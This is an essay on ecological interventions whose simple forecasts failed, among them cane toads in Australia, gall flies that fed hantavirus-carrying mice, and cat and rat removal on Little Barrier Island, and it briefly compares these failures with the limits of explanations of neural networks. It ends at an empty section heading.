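# Ecological interventions that simple models failed to predict, and what they imply for explanations of neural networks

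## What was being predicted, and with what kind of model

People have moved species around the world for centuries, often deliberately, to stock a lake with fish or control a pest with a predator. They have also removed species, usually to undo an earlier introduction. Every deliberate introduction or removal rests on a forecast of how other populations will respond. Many of these forecasts were reasonably accurate, but some missed the most important consequence, and ecologists have spent decades working out why.

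In a *species introduction*, people move a species outside its native range. People introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish from tropical South America, to Gatun Lake in Panama, and native fish populations there collapsed. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013) later used the lake to test a forecasting method in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*.

*Biological control* is the use of a living natural enemy, called the *agent*, to reduce a pest. It is *classical* when the agent comes from the pest's native range and the people releasing it expect it to establish permanently. A *non-target effect* is any effect of the agent on a species other than its target. In the 1880s an Australian insect, the cottony cushion scale, was ruining California's citrus groves. The US Department of Agriculture looked for its enemies in Australia and brought back the vedalia beetle,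 a ladybird that eats the scale. The scale was under control within two years of the release, according to *The Application of Classical Biological Control* (Sheppard, Paynter and colleagues, 2019), a technical review for the Convention on Biological Diversity.

An *eradication* is the complete removal of a species from a defined place. In 2001 New Zealand's Department of Conservation killed every rat on Campbell Island by spreading poisoned bait from helicopters. Classical biological control rarely removes a pest completely. As Sheppard and colleagues explain, it aims to make the pest so scarce that its damage no longer matters. People releasing a control agent therefore need to predict how far the pest will decline and what else the agent will eat, while people eradicating a species need to predict how all the other species will respond once it is gone.

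### Coarse models

Levins (1966) estimated in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful, one-to-one model of a living community would take perhaps a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a scientist a lifetime to measure. Computers of the day could not solve such a system, and the solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to a reader. Computers have improved since, but biological systems still have far more working parts than anyone can feasibly measure, as Lopez and Erez (2026) point out in *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology*.

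So ecologists use *coarse models*, which keep a few aggregate quantities of a system, such as population sizes, and leave out the rest. *Local dynamical equivalence of certain food webs* (2009) describes the earliest models of ocean plankton, which had one equation for nutrients, one for all the plant plankton and one for all the animal plankton.

A coarse model can still predict well. *Emergent predictability in microbial ecosystems* (2024) reports that a model with only four functional classes of microbe can explain how much methane wastewater plants produce from organic waste, even though the plants use a huge variety of microbes. Lopez and Erez give the example of Engelbert Broda, who argued in 1977 from thermodynamics alone, with almost no knowledge of the cells involved, that microbes should exist that live by oxidising ammonium without oxygen. The first empirical evidence for them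 came nearly twenty years later.

Levins noted that this simplification loses information, because different conditions can produce the same value of an aggregate quantity. His example is the "uncertainty" of an environment, which rises with changeable conditions, patchy habitat and low productivity, so a high value does not show which of them is responsible. General models also omit factors with small effects and factors that have large effects only in rare cases. The second omission ought to worry anyone planning a release, because a factor that matters only rarely will hardly show up in past data, and the release may itself be the rare case.

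### Three kinds that guided real decisions

The crudest coarse model is a *verbal chain*, a few steps of reasoning in ordinary words. For example, toads eat insects and the cane beetle is an insect, so toads will control the cane beetle. Queensland's sugar researchers released cane toads in 1935 on roughly this basis. According to the National Museum of Australia, they had not first determined whether the toads would eat cane beetles at all. People were doing this kind of thing much earlier, and in 1762 they took mynah birds from India to Mauritius to control locusts. People also use verbal chains to plan eradications, reasoning that rats eat seabird chicks, so removing the rats will lead to more seabirds. A verbal chain contains no quantities, and its conclusion can be false even if every link is true. An animal that eats insects may not eat a particular insect, or may not eat enough of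 them where they live to reduce their numbers.

In a *matching exercise*, researchers look for agents in parts of the pest's native range whose climate resembles that of the place with the problem. They then establish the agent's *host range*, the set of species on which it can feed or breed. They usually test the pest's closest relatives first, then more distant ones until the limits are clear. An agent's *fundamental* host range, the species it can live on in the laboratory, is often wider than its *realised* host range, the species it uses in the field, since a caged insect with nothing else to eat may accept a plant it would ignore outdoors. A good match shows that the agent could survive and what it might attack. It does not predict how many agents or pests there will be in ten years, and Sheppard and colleagues concede that researchers can rarely forecast an agent's effectiveness fully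 before release.

*Population equations* are the third kind of model, and the only one of the three that gives numbers over time. Boyce (2018) recalls that in 1988 John Varley, director of the Yellowstone Center for Resources, persuaded him to model how the return of wolves would affect the park's elk and other hoofed animals. Boyce's computer simulation centred on wolves and elk, with bison, moose and mule deer as other prey. Wolves returned to Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996.

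### The generalised Lotka-Volterra equation

The most widely used population model in ecology, by the account in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), is the generalised Lotka-Volterra equation. There is one such equation for each species i:

(1/N_i) dN_i/dt = r_i + Σ_j a_ij N_j

- N_i is the number of individuals of species i, or their density, and dN_i/dt is the rate at which that number changes. Dividing by N_i gives the growth rate per head.
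- r_i is the per-head growth rate that species i would have if it were very rare and no other listed species were present. It is positive for a species that can live on its own and negative for a predator that would starve.
- a_ij is the effect of one individual of species j on the per-head growth rate of species i. It is negative if j eats i or competes with it, and positive if i feeds on j.
- Σ_j is the sum over all the listed species, including i itself. The term a_ii is normally negative, because crowding slows growth.

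The full table of a_ij values is the *interaction matrix*. For S species it has S² entries (*A symmetry-based approach to species-rich ecological communities*, 2024), so even a community of 20 species needs 400 interaction values, plus 20 growth rates.

To illustrate how the equation produces a forecast, suppose a herd of elk has an r of 0.3 per year, and each elk lowers the per-head growth rate by 0.0003 through crowding. Without wolves, the herd stops growing at 1,000 elk, where 0.3 − 0.0003N = 0. If there are also ten wolves, their number stays fixed, and each lowers the per-head growth rate of the elk by 0.01, the balance becomes 0.3 − 0.0003N − 0.1 = 0, and the herd settles at about 667.

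The calculation leaves out individuals, behaviour, space and evolution. A calf and a healthy adult count the same, and elk cannot learn to avoid a valley where wolves hunt. Every wolf affects every elk equally wherever they are, an assumption that modellers call "well-mixed". The a_ij are constants, so evolution cannot change them. The equation also has no saturation and only pairwise effects, as *Modeling biological networks* (2021) points out. A wolf in the model goes on killing in proportion to the number of elk, however full it is, and a third species cannot change how wolves and elk affect each other.

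Ecological models also leave out any species that nobody listed. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (Pessoa, 2024) makes a point about network models in neuroscience that applies directly here. Whoever lists the parts decides in advance what can play a role in the explanation, and in many biological systems no one can write that list beforehand.

Modellers can and do add most of these things back one at a time, but each addition gives them more numbers to measure. A close fit to past counts does not show that the resulting model is good enough. Lopez and Erez insist that a model claimed to predict must be tested on data that were not used to fit it. For a release into a new country, data that fully meet that standard are available only after the release.

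### Four ways a forecast can fail

Suppose the model forecast 667 elk for the invented herd and the eventual count is 333. The model may have a *missing component*, such as ten predators of another species that kill as many elk as the wolves do. It may have a *wrong parameter*, if each wolf lowers the elk's growth rate by 0.02 rather than 0.01. Or it may have a *parameter that changes*, if 0.01 was correct at first but the value gradually rose to 0.02 as the wolves became better hunters. All three give exactly 333 elk, so the final count can't show which one occurred, although they need quite different remedies. The fourth kind of failure, a *correct warning that was ignored*, lies outside the model. Someone forecast 333, or at least forecast trouble, and the people in charge went ahead anyway.

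Missing components probably explain at least part of the failure at Yellowstone. Boyce told The Wildlife Society that his model tracked events well for about ten years. After that, bears took more elk calves, cougars came back and bison multiplied, and all three became important to the system. But the simulation had included bison from the start as alternative prey, so missing species cannot explain the whole failure. Models of wolves and elk had also predicted that elk would decline by 5 to 30 per cent, but in some areas they declined by more than half. How much of that decline was due to wolves is still disputed. The National Park Service's *The Challenge of Understanding Northern Yellowstone Elk Dynamics after Wolf Reintroduction* explains that several possible causes varied enormously in the same years, with no control or replicate, and predicts that the question will stay unsettled for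 the foreseeable future.

The peacock bass is a better example of wrong parameters. Aufderheide and colleagues built a food-web model of Gatun Lake with twelve groups of species and compared its output with what had happened after the bass arrived. The model predicted the direction of change correctly for nine groups and incorrectly for three: the black tern, the blackbelt cichlid, and a group of small fish that includes the sailfin molly. They had estimated their parameters from simple scaling rules rather than from observations in the lake, and they suspect that this caused the errors. That is plausible but not certain, because their method is strictly valid only for small disturbances and the arrival of the bass was not a small one.

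Australian authorities released the myxoma virus in the 1950s, and it killed enormous numbers of rabbits until the survivors' descendants began to show resistance. A model parameter for the virus's lethality could therefore have been accurate in the first year and badly wrong some years later.

The cane toad is an example of an ignored warning. The entomologist Walter Froggatt objected early enough to win a federal ban on further releases, but the prime minister lifted it in 1936 under pressure from Queensland and the press. A better equation would not have helped. Such cases are worth separating from the other three kinds, because what looks like a failure of prediction often resulted from who had the power to decide.

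These cases are relevant to researchers who study artificial neural networks, because they also replace a large system with a short account. A neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain how its internal parts do this, and a typical explanation picks out a few components and treats the rest as unimportant. Researchers check the explanation on one set of inputs and may then rely on it for others. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was built or checked and those in which it is used. A biological control agent tested in a laboratory cage and then released across a continent undergoes one too. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network. It changes the weights, so an explanation that was right beforehand may go out of date, as the estimate for the rabbits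 did. The comparison is limited because a researcher can read every weight and run the same network a thousand times, while nobody can rerun Yellowstone. Researchers can therefore test by experiment whether explanations of networks fail in similar ways.

### The famous cases are not a random sample

Of the weeds that people have targeted with biological control, 65.7 per cent came under at least some degree of control, according to a summary by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean. Sheppard and colleagues describe the well-known harms as a small number of early cases, mostly involving generalist predators such as cats, mongooses and cane toads, from before risk assessments were required. Their review is partly meant to encourage governments to consider the method, but the basic point holds. Because these cases became famous for the harm they did, they can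 help explain how forecasts go wrong but are little use for estimating how often. Releases that simply die out get little attention, although about two thirds of the insects released against insect pests never established. The record may also understate harm. Sheppard and colleagues note that indirect harm to native species, for instance through competition for food, has been studied much less than direct attack, most likely because it is less obvious and harder to measure. Some releases recorded as harmless may therefore not have been examined closely.

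## The cane toad in Australia

Queensland's sugar growers began losing serious amounts of cane to white grubs in the 1880s. The grubs, which are the larvae of native beetles, kill the plants by eating the roots. Under pressure from the growers, the state set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900, and by 1935 its entomologists had been studying the beetles for about 25 years. They had tried insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and native insects, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, a factsheet from an Australian research centre for invasive species. Each method was too expensive, too hard to obtain or ineffective.

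### The decision of 1935

At a 1932 congress of sugar technologists in Puerto Rico, Raquel Dexter gave a paper on using toads against the beetles in the island's cane fields. According to Luke Keogh's *Introducing the cane toad*, in the Queensland Historical Atlas, the paper impressed the session's chair, Cyril Pemberton, so much that he took toads home to Hawaii. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau attended the same congress and also reported favourably. In June 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery went to Honolulu, caught 51 male and 51 female toads on suburban lawns, and shipped them to an experimental farm near Cairns. All but one survived the journey. They laid eggs about a week after entering their pen, and on 19 August, less than two months after the toads landed, Mungomery and his assistant released 2,400 toads in the surrounding district.

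In the 1920s an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, brought Australia's prickly-pear cactus under control, and the historian Peter Griggs has speculated that this success encouraged the bureau to try the toad. The moth was a poor precedent, because its caterpillars eat cactus and little else, while a toad eats almost any small animal it can catch. But few people in authority objected. An article in The Conversation lists the toad's supporters as the sugar industry, the Queensland government and its premier, the national science body CSIR, the Commonwealth government and the prime minister.

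*TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Simon Miller, State Library of Queensland, 2012) reprints a newspaper report of a growers' conference that gives the reasoning for introducing the toads. Toads were already eating the adult beetles of white grubs in Puerto Rico. They lived everywhere from Mexico to Argentina, so they would probably thrive in North Queensland. They fed at night, so they would rarely meet the useful insects that were active by day. And there was no evidence that they would do harm. The argument was verbal, with a rough climate match, and nobody used a quantitative model. The bureau did not estimate how many toads a field would need or how many beetles a toad would eat, and it skipped the feeding trials that could have supplied the second number.

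Mungomery knew the general risk. In 1934 he had written that the path to success in biological control was "strewn with the remains of optimistic attempts". *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2015) opens its account of the toad with this passage.

Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, heard about the release from Pemberton, who praised it while passing through Sydney. Froggatt published a paper warning that the toad had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Other scientists called him "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias". The publisher's summary of Turvey's *Cane Toads* describes Froggatt as a lone voice, although Miller notes that beekeepers had worried about the toads from the start. The federal ban he won on further releases lasted less than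 a year, and in September 1936 the bureau's staff released thousands more young toads.

### Why the toads did not help the cane

In 1935, as the toads arrived, the *Morning Bulletin* of Rockhampton described a flaw in the plan. Puerto Rico's beetles fed in trees at night and returned to the soil each morning, so toads on the ground had two chances a day to catch them. Queensland's worst pest, the greyback beetle, stayed in the trees for about 14 days after emerging from the soil and came down only to lay its eggs. Over a fortnight, a Puerto Rican beetle would pass the toads 28 times and a greyback about twice. The newspaper concluded that success would depend on how long the beetles stayed within reach, which people could find out only once the toads were numerous.

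In Lotka-Volterra terms, the bureau took the coefficient for the toad's effect on one beetle species and applied it to another, for which the true value was probably close to zero. The grubs, which do the damage, lived underground, where the toads couldn't reach them.

In 1947 Bell, by then the bureau's director, admitted to a Brisbane newspaper that toads had not been much use against cane beetles, though he still credited them with controlling another pest, the cane borer. But at about the same time, his department told worried graziers that toads had greatly reduced the beetle problem. Mungomery's chapter on insects in the bureau's 1950 history of its first fifty years omitted the toad. Growers now rely on chemical pesticides, and *Transcriptomics Reveal Several Novel Viruses from Canegrubs* still ranks the greyback as the industry's most damaging grub.

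It took until 2020 for anyone to evaluate the toads' effect on the crop properly. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, analysed sugar production and found no significant increase after the toads' release. They suggest that any good the toads did by eating pests may have been cancelled by harm to the crop through three indirect routes:

- Toads eat ants, and some of those ants prey on the beetles.
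- Toads poison monitor lizards, which also eat the beetles.
- Rodents can eat toads without ill effect, and they may have become more common and eaten more cane.

These explanations are possible, but the production figures are not enough to confirm them. Sugar output also depends on weather, cane varieties and pesticides, so it could have stayed flat because these factors hid a small benefit from the toads. It could equally have stayed flat because the toads hardly touched the beetles, in which case the indirect routes are not needed to explain the failure.

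### How a toad kills a predator

Bell told the same newspaper in 1947 that the toad had killed vast numbers of snakes, usually dying in the process. He considered this an unsuspected virtue, but killing predators is the main way toads harm Australian wildlife.

A threatened toad oozes a poison that acts on the heart from large glands behind its head. Toads of this family had never lived in Australia, so local predators had no resistance to the poison and no reason to avoid the toads. A lizard that eats frogs sees what looks like a large, slow frog and bites. Most Australian predators that try to eat an adult toad die within minutes, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024), so they have no chance to learn from the mistake. Even a toad long dead on a road holds enough poison to kill.

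A better model than the one Queensland used would also have failed to predict that toads would kill the predators that ate them. Someone filling in an interaction matrix from a list of who eats whom would enter a positive number for the effect of toads on lizards, since food helps a predator population grow. The correct number was negative and very large. Froggatt warned that the toad would multiply because it had no enemies, but he did not foresee that animals would die from trying to eat it.

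Several species suffered severe losses. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier studies in which yellow-spotted monitors, tropical lizards up to two metres long, declined by more than 90 per cent after toads arrived. Poisoning is clearly the cause, because monitors trained to refuse toads survive better. Surveys of freshwater crocodiles in different rivers found declines of 65, 70 and 77 per cent, though some populations that rarely feed on land were unharmed. *Live Fast, Die Young* (Ward-Fear, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports massive declines in northern quolls, which are cat-like marsupial predators. Quolls are also threatened by feral predators. *Australia's smallest quoll returns to north Queensland* (Eco News, 2026) reports the release of 18 northern quolls into a sanctuary with a fence that keeps these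 predators out.

Surveys can easily miss a large decline. On the Daly River, researchers who counted crocodiles by day in May and June found no effect of toads, while others who counted by spotlight between July and September found that numbers had fallen rapidly, by 64 per cent. Toads mostly kill small crocodiles, and Ward-Fear and colleagues suspect that the daytime counts missed them.

### Forecasts of harm that were too high

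After 1935, people went from underestimating the harm toads would do to overestimating it. Shine (2010), in *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*, concluded that toads had not driven any native species to extinction, and that many animals people thought were in danger were unaffected. Many birds and rodents tolerate the poison, and many frog-eaters refuse toads instinctively or quickly learn to. Froggatt had predicted that toads would eat the eggs and nestlings of "all our ground-nesting birds". Toads now live alongside 80 such species, and *How many of Australia's ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk* reports minimal impact in the available data, but calls for more detailed field observations.

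Froggatt and later researchers also expected toads to harm native frogs, and experiments supported this. Native tadpoles die by the thousands when they try to eat toad eggs, and young frogs die when they try to eat young toads. Toads also compete with frogs for food and can pass parasites to them. Brown and Shine (2016), in *Frogs in the spotlight*, could check the prediction because they had been counting frogs at Fogg Dam, near Darwin, for about six years when toads arrived in 2005. They counted on 4,637 nights over 16 years. Numbers fluctuated sharply from year to year, but three of the four main species reached their highest numbers after the toads came, and Brown and Shine conclude that none was less common at the end than at the beginning.

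That conclusion is slightly too optimistic, because the rocket frog declined significantly over the 16 years, from 0.24 sightings a night in the first year to 0.14 in the last. Dahl's aquatic frog also had a lower average in the last year than in the first, but its numbers varied so much that the difference may not reflect a real decline. Still, frog numbers did not collapse overall. One likely reason is that the toads also killed most of the large lizards that ate frogs. The enclosures showed the harm toads did to frogs but not this benefit.

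A forecast based only on toxicity also leaves out much of what determines whether snakes survive. A toad kills a snake only if the snake is willing to eat it and can swallow one big enough to be fatal. After toads arrived, red-bellied black snakes became less likely to attack them, better at tolerating the poison and less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them. Some of these changes evolved. Evolution also produced faster toads at the invasion front, which made forecasts of their spread inaccurate. Shine still lists snakes of this family among the large predators that toads may endanger, so the early alarm had some basis.

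### Two similar lizards with different fates

Two monitor lizards are the clearest example of species that were forecast to respond alike to the toad but did not. The lace monitor of the east coast and the yellow-spotted monitor of the tropical north are both large and eat a wide range of animals. Toad poison can kill both, and neither has evolved resistance. Early studies found fewer lace monitors where toads had recently arrived, so it was reasonable to expect both species to collapse.

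Pettit and colleagues surveyed lace monitors at 21 sites and yellow-spotted monitors at 24, using searches and baited cameras. Some sites had no toads yet and others had had them for up to 80 years, so the researchers could infer long-term changes by comparing sites. Yellow-spotted monitors were scarce wherever toads had arrived, with no sign of recovery at most sites. Lace monitors showed no significant drop when toads arrived, although their numbers were lower at sites that toads had occupied for an intermediate time, which the researchers could not explain. Comparing sites is weaker evidence than repeated counts at one site, because the sites may have differed before the toads came, but the contrast between the species is large.

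Yellow-spotted monitors and lace monitors react similarly to their first toad, so that reaction does not explain why toads affected the two species differently. In *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*, Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020) offered toad legs and harmless food to wild monitors at 41 sites. Sixty per cent of the lizards of each species ate the toad leg at sites without toads, and none did at sites with them. The species may differ in how fast they learn, since in earlier trials every inexperienced yellow-spotted monitor ate a second toad when offered one and no lace monitor did. Yellow-spotted monitors in invaded areas refuse toads but remain rare, so learning was evidently not enough for them.

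Habitat probably matters too. Yellow-spotted monitors hunt along water, and late in the dry season they and the toads crowd around the same shrinking pools. Lace monitors live in forest, often far from water, and hunt largely in trees, where toads seldom go. Lace monitors also have more to eat besides toads. The surveys recorded 1.7 small mammals per count on the east coast and 0.14 in the tropics, where cats, fire and farming had probably reduced them before the toads came. Yellow-spotted monitors have stayed common at a few invaded sites with unusually rich food, including a fish farm and beaches where turtles nest. But they were also common at toad-free sites in the north-west where the surveys found hardly any small mammals, which counts against the food explanation. Pettit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their counts may have missed mammals that are abundant only in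 some seasons or years.

Ward-Fear and colleagues suggest that the lizards' early maturity and short lives may also make them more willing to eat toads. They radio-tracked 110 yellow-spotted monitors and found that the animals mature before they are a year old, and that females rarely live beyond two years or males beyond four. They have to eat a lot in that time, which may favour individuals that try unfamiliar food. This is plausible, but the toad-leg trials give it little support, because lace monitors were just as willing to eat their first toad.

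Shine's review lists the general risk factors: living where toads live, eating frogs, being large, learning slowly and having no inherited resistance to the poison. Only the last is chemical. A laboratory test of the poison would have given nearly the same result for both monitors, so it could not have predicted which species' population would collapse.

### Teaching predators to avoid toads

If a predator dies because its first toad is a large one, a safer first toad might save it. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues tested this with freshwater crocodiles in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, as toads spread through the region. They removed the most poisonous parts from dead toads, injected the remains with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and hung 2,395 of these baits beside rivers and pools. Crocodiles took 92 per cent of the baits on the first night and 51 per cent by the fifth.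 Loss of appetite alone doesn't explain the drop, because at one crowded, isolated pool on the last day they took 76 per cent of the chicken baits and only 26 per cent of the toads.

Toads reached Danggu Geikie Gorge in 2019. Rangers found dead crocodiles amounting to 33 per cent of the local population that year and 30 per cent in 2020. After the baiting in September and October 2021 they found three more, or 1.5 per cent, and the researchers report a 95 per cent fall in deaths. However, that figure compares a whole dry season with the end of one. Over the full 2022 season, which is a fairer comparison, deaths were 11 per cent, a drop of nearly two thirds. At a nearby site without baits, deaths were 40 per cent in 2021 and 36 per cent in 2022. Baiting therefore seems to have worked, although there was only one unbaited site, with about 22 crocodiles.

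In *Teacher toads*, Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues (2024) trained yellow-spotted monitors with living toads. They released eggs, tadpoles and very young toads, whose poison is strong enough to make a large lizard sick but too weak to kill it. The crocodile researchers report similar success with this method. Protection may need renewing, because when the crocodile researchers baited one gorge again a year later, the crocodiles took many of the toads at first, though they stopped sooner than they had the year before. Ward-Fear and colleagues recommend several years of training after toads arrive. Once toads breed at a site, young predators may be able to learn from the small toads already there.

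## Effects that pass through other species

Cane toads probably helped some Australian frogs by killing lizards that ate the frogs. This is an *indirect effect*, in which one species affects another through at least one other species. People planning a release or a removal usually consider a single link, such as flies eating a weed or cats eating seabirds, and they often describe it correctly. The unexpected effect involves a species further along the chain, which the planners left out because it seemed unrelated to the pest.

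### Gall flies, deer mice and a virus

In the early 1970s biologists released two European gall flies against spotted knapweed, a European plant that has overrun dry grassland in western North America. The flies lay their eggs in the young flowerheads, where the larvae make the plant grow galls around them. This cut seed production substantially, but the weed kept spreading. The flies still attacked only knapweeds 30 years later, so by the usual standard they were safe. With so many flowerheads to breed in, they became many times denser than in Europe.

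The larvae stay in the seedheads from September to June, and deer mice eat them. The larvae make up at least half of the mice's diet in most months and about 85 per cent in midwinter, when mice would normally run short of food. Deer mice are the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a lung disease in people. The disease kills 37 per cent of those who develop it. *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (Pearson and Callaway, 2006) investigates whether the flies had increased the number of infected mice.

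The study covered eight sites across western Montana. Each had one trapping grid where knapweed covered less than 2 per cent of the ground and two where it covered more than 20 per cent. Every spring from 2001 to 2003, researchers trapped mice on each grid for four days and tested their blood for antibodies to the virus. The knapweed-infested grids usually had more than 200 larvae per half square metre, and the others fewer than 25. In 2002 and 2003, the infested grids had about twice as many mice, and more than three times as many mice with antibodies.

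Knapweed might have helped the mice in another way, such as by sheltering them, but a drought in the spring of 2000 provided a test. Many plants did not flower that year, so the number of larvae fell by about 70 per cent, while the ground cover measured the next year was much the same as in later years. In the spring of 2001 the infested grids had no more mice than the others, so the mice seem to have depended on the larvae rather than the plants.

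The evidence about the virus is weaker. The difference in the number of infected mice was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the proportion of mice infected was not significantly higher on the infested grids (p = 0.065). The drought year did not differ significantly from the others in this respect. Pearson and Callaway did not measure human infections. They point out that Montana had the second-highest rate of the disease per person in the United States, but that rate may have other causes.

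If the gall flies had controlled knapweed better, they would probably have fed fewer mice. An agent that controls its pest destroys its own food supply and becomes scarce, but the flies damaged knapweed too little to run short of flowerheads. Pearson and Callaway conclude that an agent's effectiveness matters as much for safety as its host range does. This is a problem for anyone planning a release, because effectiveness is much harder to forecast than host range.

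### Pigs, eagles and foxes

Abundant prey can endanger a rarer species by feeding a predator that eats both, which ecologists call *hyperpredation*. *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* explains that the abundant prey lets the predator population grow, and the extra predators then do more damage to scarce native prey.

The best-known case is the island fox, which is about the size of a house cat and lives only on the Channel Islands off southern California. On the northern islands its numbers fell by more than 90 per cent in the 1990s. In 2002, Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp proposed that golden eagles from the mainland had begun to breed on the islands and were killing foxes. There were too few foxes to support a resident eagle population, but Santa Cruz Island also had thousands of feral pigs, whose piglets gave the eagles steady food.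 The pigs could withstand the losses because they breed quickly and soon grow too large for an eagle to kill. The foxes have few young, are active by day and had no experience of such a predator. In the researchers' population model, the pigs supported enough eagles to push the foxes towards extinction.

Pigs had lived on Santa Cruz for more than a century before golden eagles settled there, so the pigs do not explain why the eagles came when they did. Bald eagles, which mostly eat fish, may have kept golden eagles away from the islands until the pesticide DDT wiped out the bald eagles there.

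*Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* (2009) argues that removing the pigs, the obvious remedy, could have wiped out the foxes if managers had done it before removing the eagles. As few as seven eagles could have caused the foxes' original decline, and at least six pairs had nested on the island. Without pigs, the eagles would have turned to whatever prey remained, as golden eagles in Idaho did when jackrabbits became scarce. The evidence from Santa Cruz is thin because the researchers could examine only one nesting attempt after the pigs had gone, though that pair had taken more native prey, including foxes. By then, managers had moved most of the eagles off the island, and the foxes later recovered.

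### Shrimp and salmon at Flathead Lake

Kokanee are salmon that spend their whole lives in fresh water and feed on zooplankton, which are tiny drifting animals. In the mid-twentieth century, fishery managers in western North America began stocking lakes with opossum shrimp, expecting the larger prey to produce larger fish. Kootenay Lake in British Columbia was one of the first, and kokanee in one arm of it grew bigger because currents there carried the shrimp over a shallow sill, where the fish could catch them in daylight. Managers elsewhere copied the stocking, but most of their lakes had no such sill.

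Shrimp drifted into Flathead Lake in Montana from stocked lakes upstream. Researchers first found them there in 1982, and their numbers peaked in 1986 at about 125 under each square metre of the lake's surface. According to The Montana Professor (2012), the shrimp were of little use to the kokanee, which hunt by sight, because they spent the day out of view on the lake bottom and rose at night to feed. They ate the large water fleas that kokanee depend on, leaving mostly smaller plankton. The kokanee fishery collapsed at about the time shrimp numbers peaked. Eagles had gathered at McDonald Creek every autumn to eat spawning kokanee, and visitors to Glacier National Park had gathered to watch them, but both stopped coming in large numbers.

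Competition for food was probably not the only cause. Flathead also contained lake trout, an introduced predator. Young lake trout feed near the bottom, where the shrimp gave them new food. The growing trout population then ate more kokanee, so the shrimp may also have harmed the kokanee as the pigs harmed the foxes. According to the Flathead Beacon, lake trout, lake whitefish and shrimp now dominate the lake's food web, and native trout have declined sharply.

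The managers were right that kokanee eat opossum shrimp. But in Flathead Lake the two were rarely in the same place when there was enough light for kokanee to hunt, and a model that assumes the species are evenly mixed would leave this out.

### What happens when the cats go

People have introduced cats and rats to many islands. The cats eat birds and rats, and the rats eat the birds' eggs and chicks. Removing the cats may let the rats multiply and harm the birds more than the cats did. This is an example of *mesopredator release*, in which a smaller predator multiplies after the removal of a larger one that suppressed it.

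Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara modelled this in 1999, with one population equation each for cats, rats and birds. In their model, removing the cats spares birds but also spares rats, which also eat birds. Depending on how heavily the cats and rats prey on the other species, the birds may do well or the rats may wipe them out. Cats can therefore protect the birds they eat, and in the extreme case nobody should remove cats from an island without removing the rats too.

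Other ecologists objected that this account doesn't fit seabirds well. A cat can kill a seabird at any age, while a small rat mostly takes eggs and chicks. Seabirds live for many years and raise few young, so a colony can survive several bad breeding seasons more easily than the loss of many adults. Smaller predators also don't always increase when larger ones are removed. Scimex's *When the stoat's away, the rats will play in South Island forests* reports that rodents increased in New Zealand beech forest after people trapped stoats, but that earlier research in North Island mixed forests had not found this increase.

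### Little Barrier Island

The first good field evidence came from Little Barrier Island, or Hauturu, a forested reserve of about 31 square kilometres off northern New Zealand. Cook's petrel, a small seabird that lays one egg a year, nests there in burrows. Rangers removed the last cats in 1980, partly to protect the petrels, and the Department of Conservation poisoned the island's Pacific rats in 2004. Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* describes how Matt Rayner, then at the University of Auckland, and his colleagues combined nest records dating back to the early 1970s with their own from 2004 to 2007.

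With both cats and rats on the island, 32 per cent of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick, according to the NZ Herald. With only rats the figure was 9 per cent, and with neither it was 59 per cent. Rayner and colleagues (2007) concluded that the cats had been limiting the number of rats. They compared different years on a single island, so weather or food at sea could have contributed, but breeding success fell after the cats were removed and rose after the rats were removed, as expected under mesopredator release.

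The effect also varied with altitude. About 90 per cent of the petrels nest high on the island, where breeding improved greatly once the rats were gone. Breeding changed little lower down, probably because the rats there had plenty of other food and took fewer eggs and chicks. Anyone who had studied only the low burrows would have concluded that rats had little effect on breeding.

Courchamp's model came more than 20 years after people decided to remove the cats, too late to inform that decision. But ecologists had recognised the problem before the rats were gone. Imber, West and Cooper (2003) reported in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)* that the petrel's breeding had deteriorated seriously after the cats' removal, and called the rats a major threat.

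The forecast for removing the rats was based on results from another island. A statement published by Scoop (2004) predicted thousands more chicks a year, because survival on Codfish Island had risen from 15 to 85 per cent in the first year without rats. On Little Barrier the improvement was smaller but in the predicted direction. This method requires a similar island where someone has already tried the same intervention, but it doesn't require an interaction matrix.

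Conservationists who had worked on Little Barrier compared the official predictions with what had happened by about 2017. Most of the predictions about rats were correct. All but one of the species expected to benefit from the rats' removal showed signs of recovery, and catches of skinks, a group of small lizards, rose 18-fold. Forest birds as a whole did not increase as expected. Nobody had predicted the fall in Cook's petrel breeding after the cats were removed, and skinks may have suffered in the same way, since fewer were trapped between the two eradications. Some surprises were welcome. In 2013 researchers unexpectedly found the New Zealand storm petrel, a bird once thought extinct, breeding on the island. The reviewers wanted to win public support for eradications, so they had a reason to stress the successes, but they also listed the failed predictions.

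Removing the cats helped the black petrel. Before the eradication, cats killed up to 67 per cent of its fledglings as they left their burrows, and in some years more than a quarter of the adults at the colony. Breeding success rose from 50 per cent in 1977 to about 72 per cent in 1996, when the cats had gone but the rats were still there. The black petrel is much larger than the petrel that the removal harmed, which probably made its eggs and chicks harder for a small rat to take. A model with a single equation for "birds" would not have predicted this difference.

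### Macquarie Island

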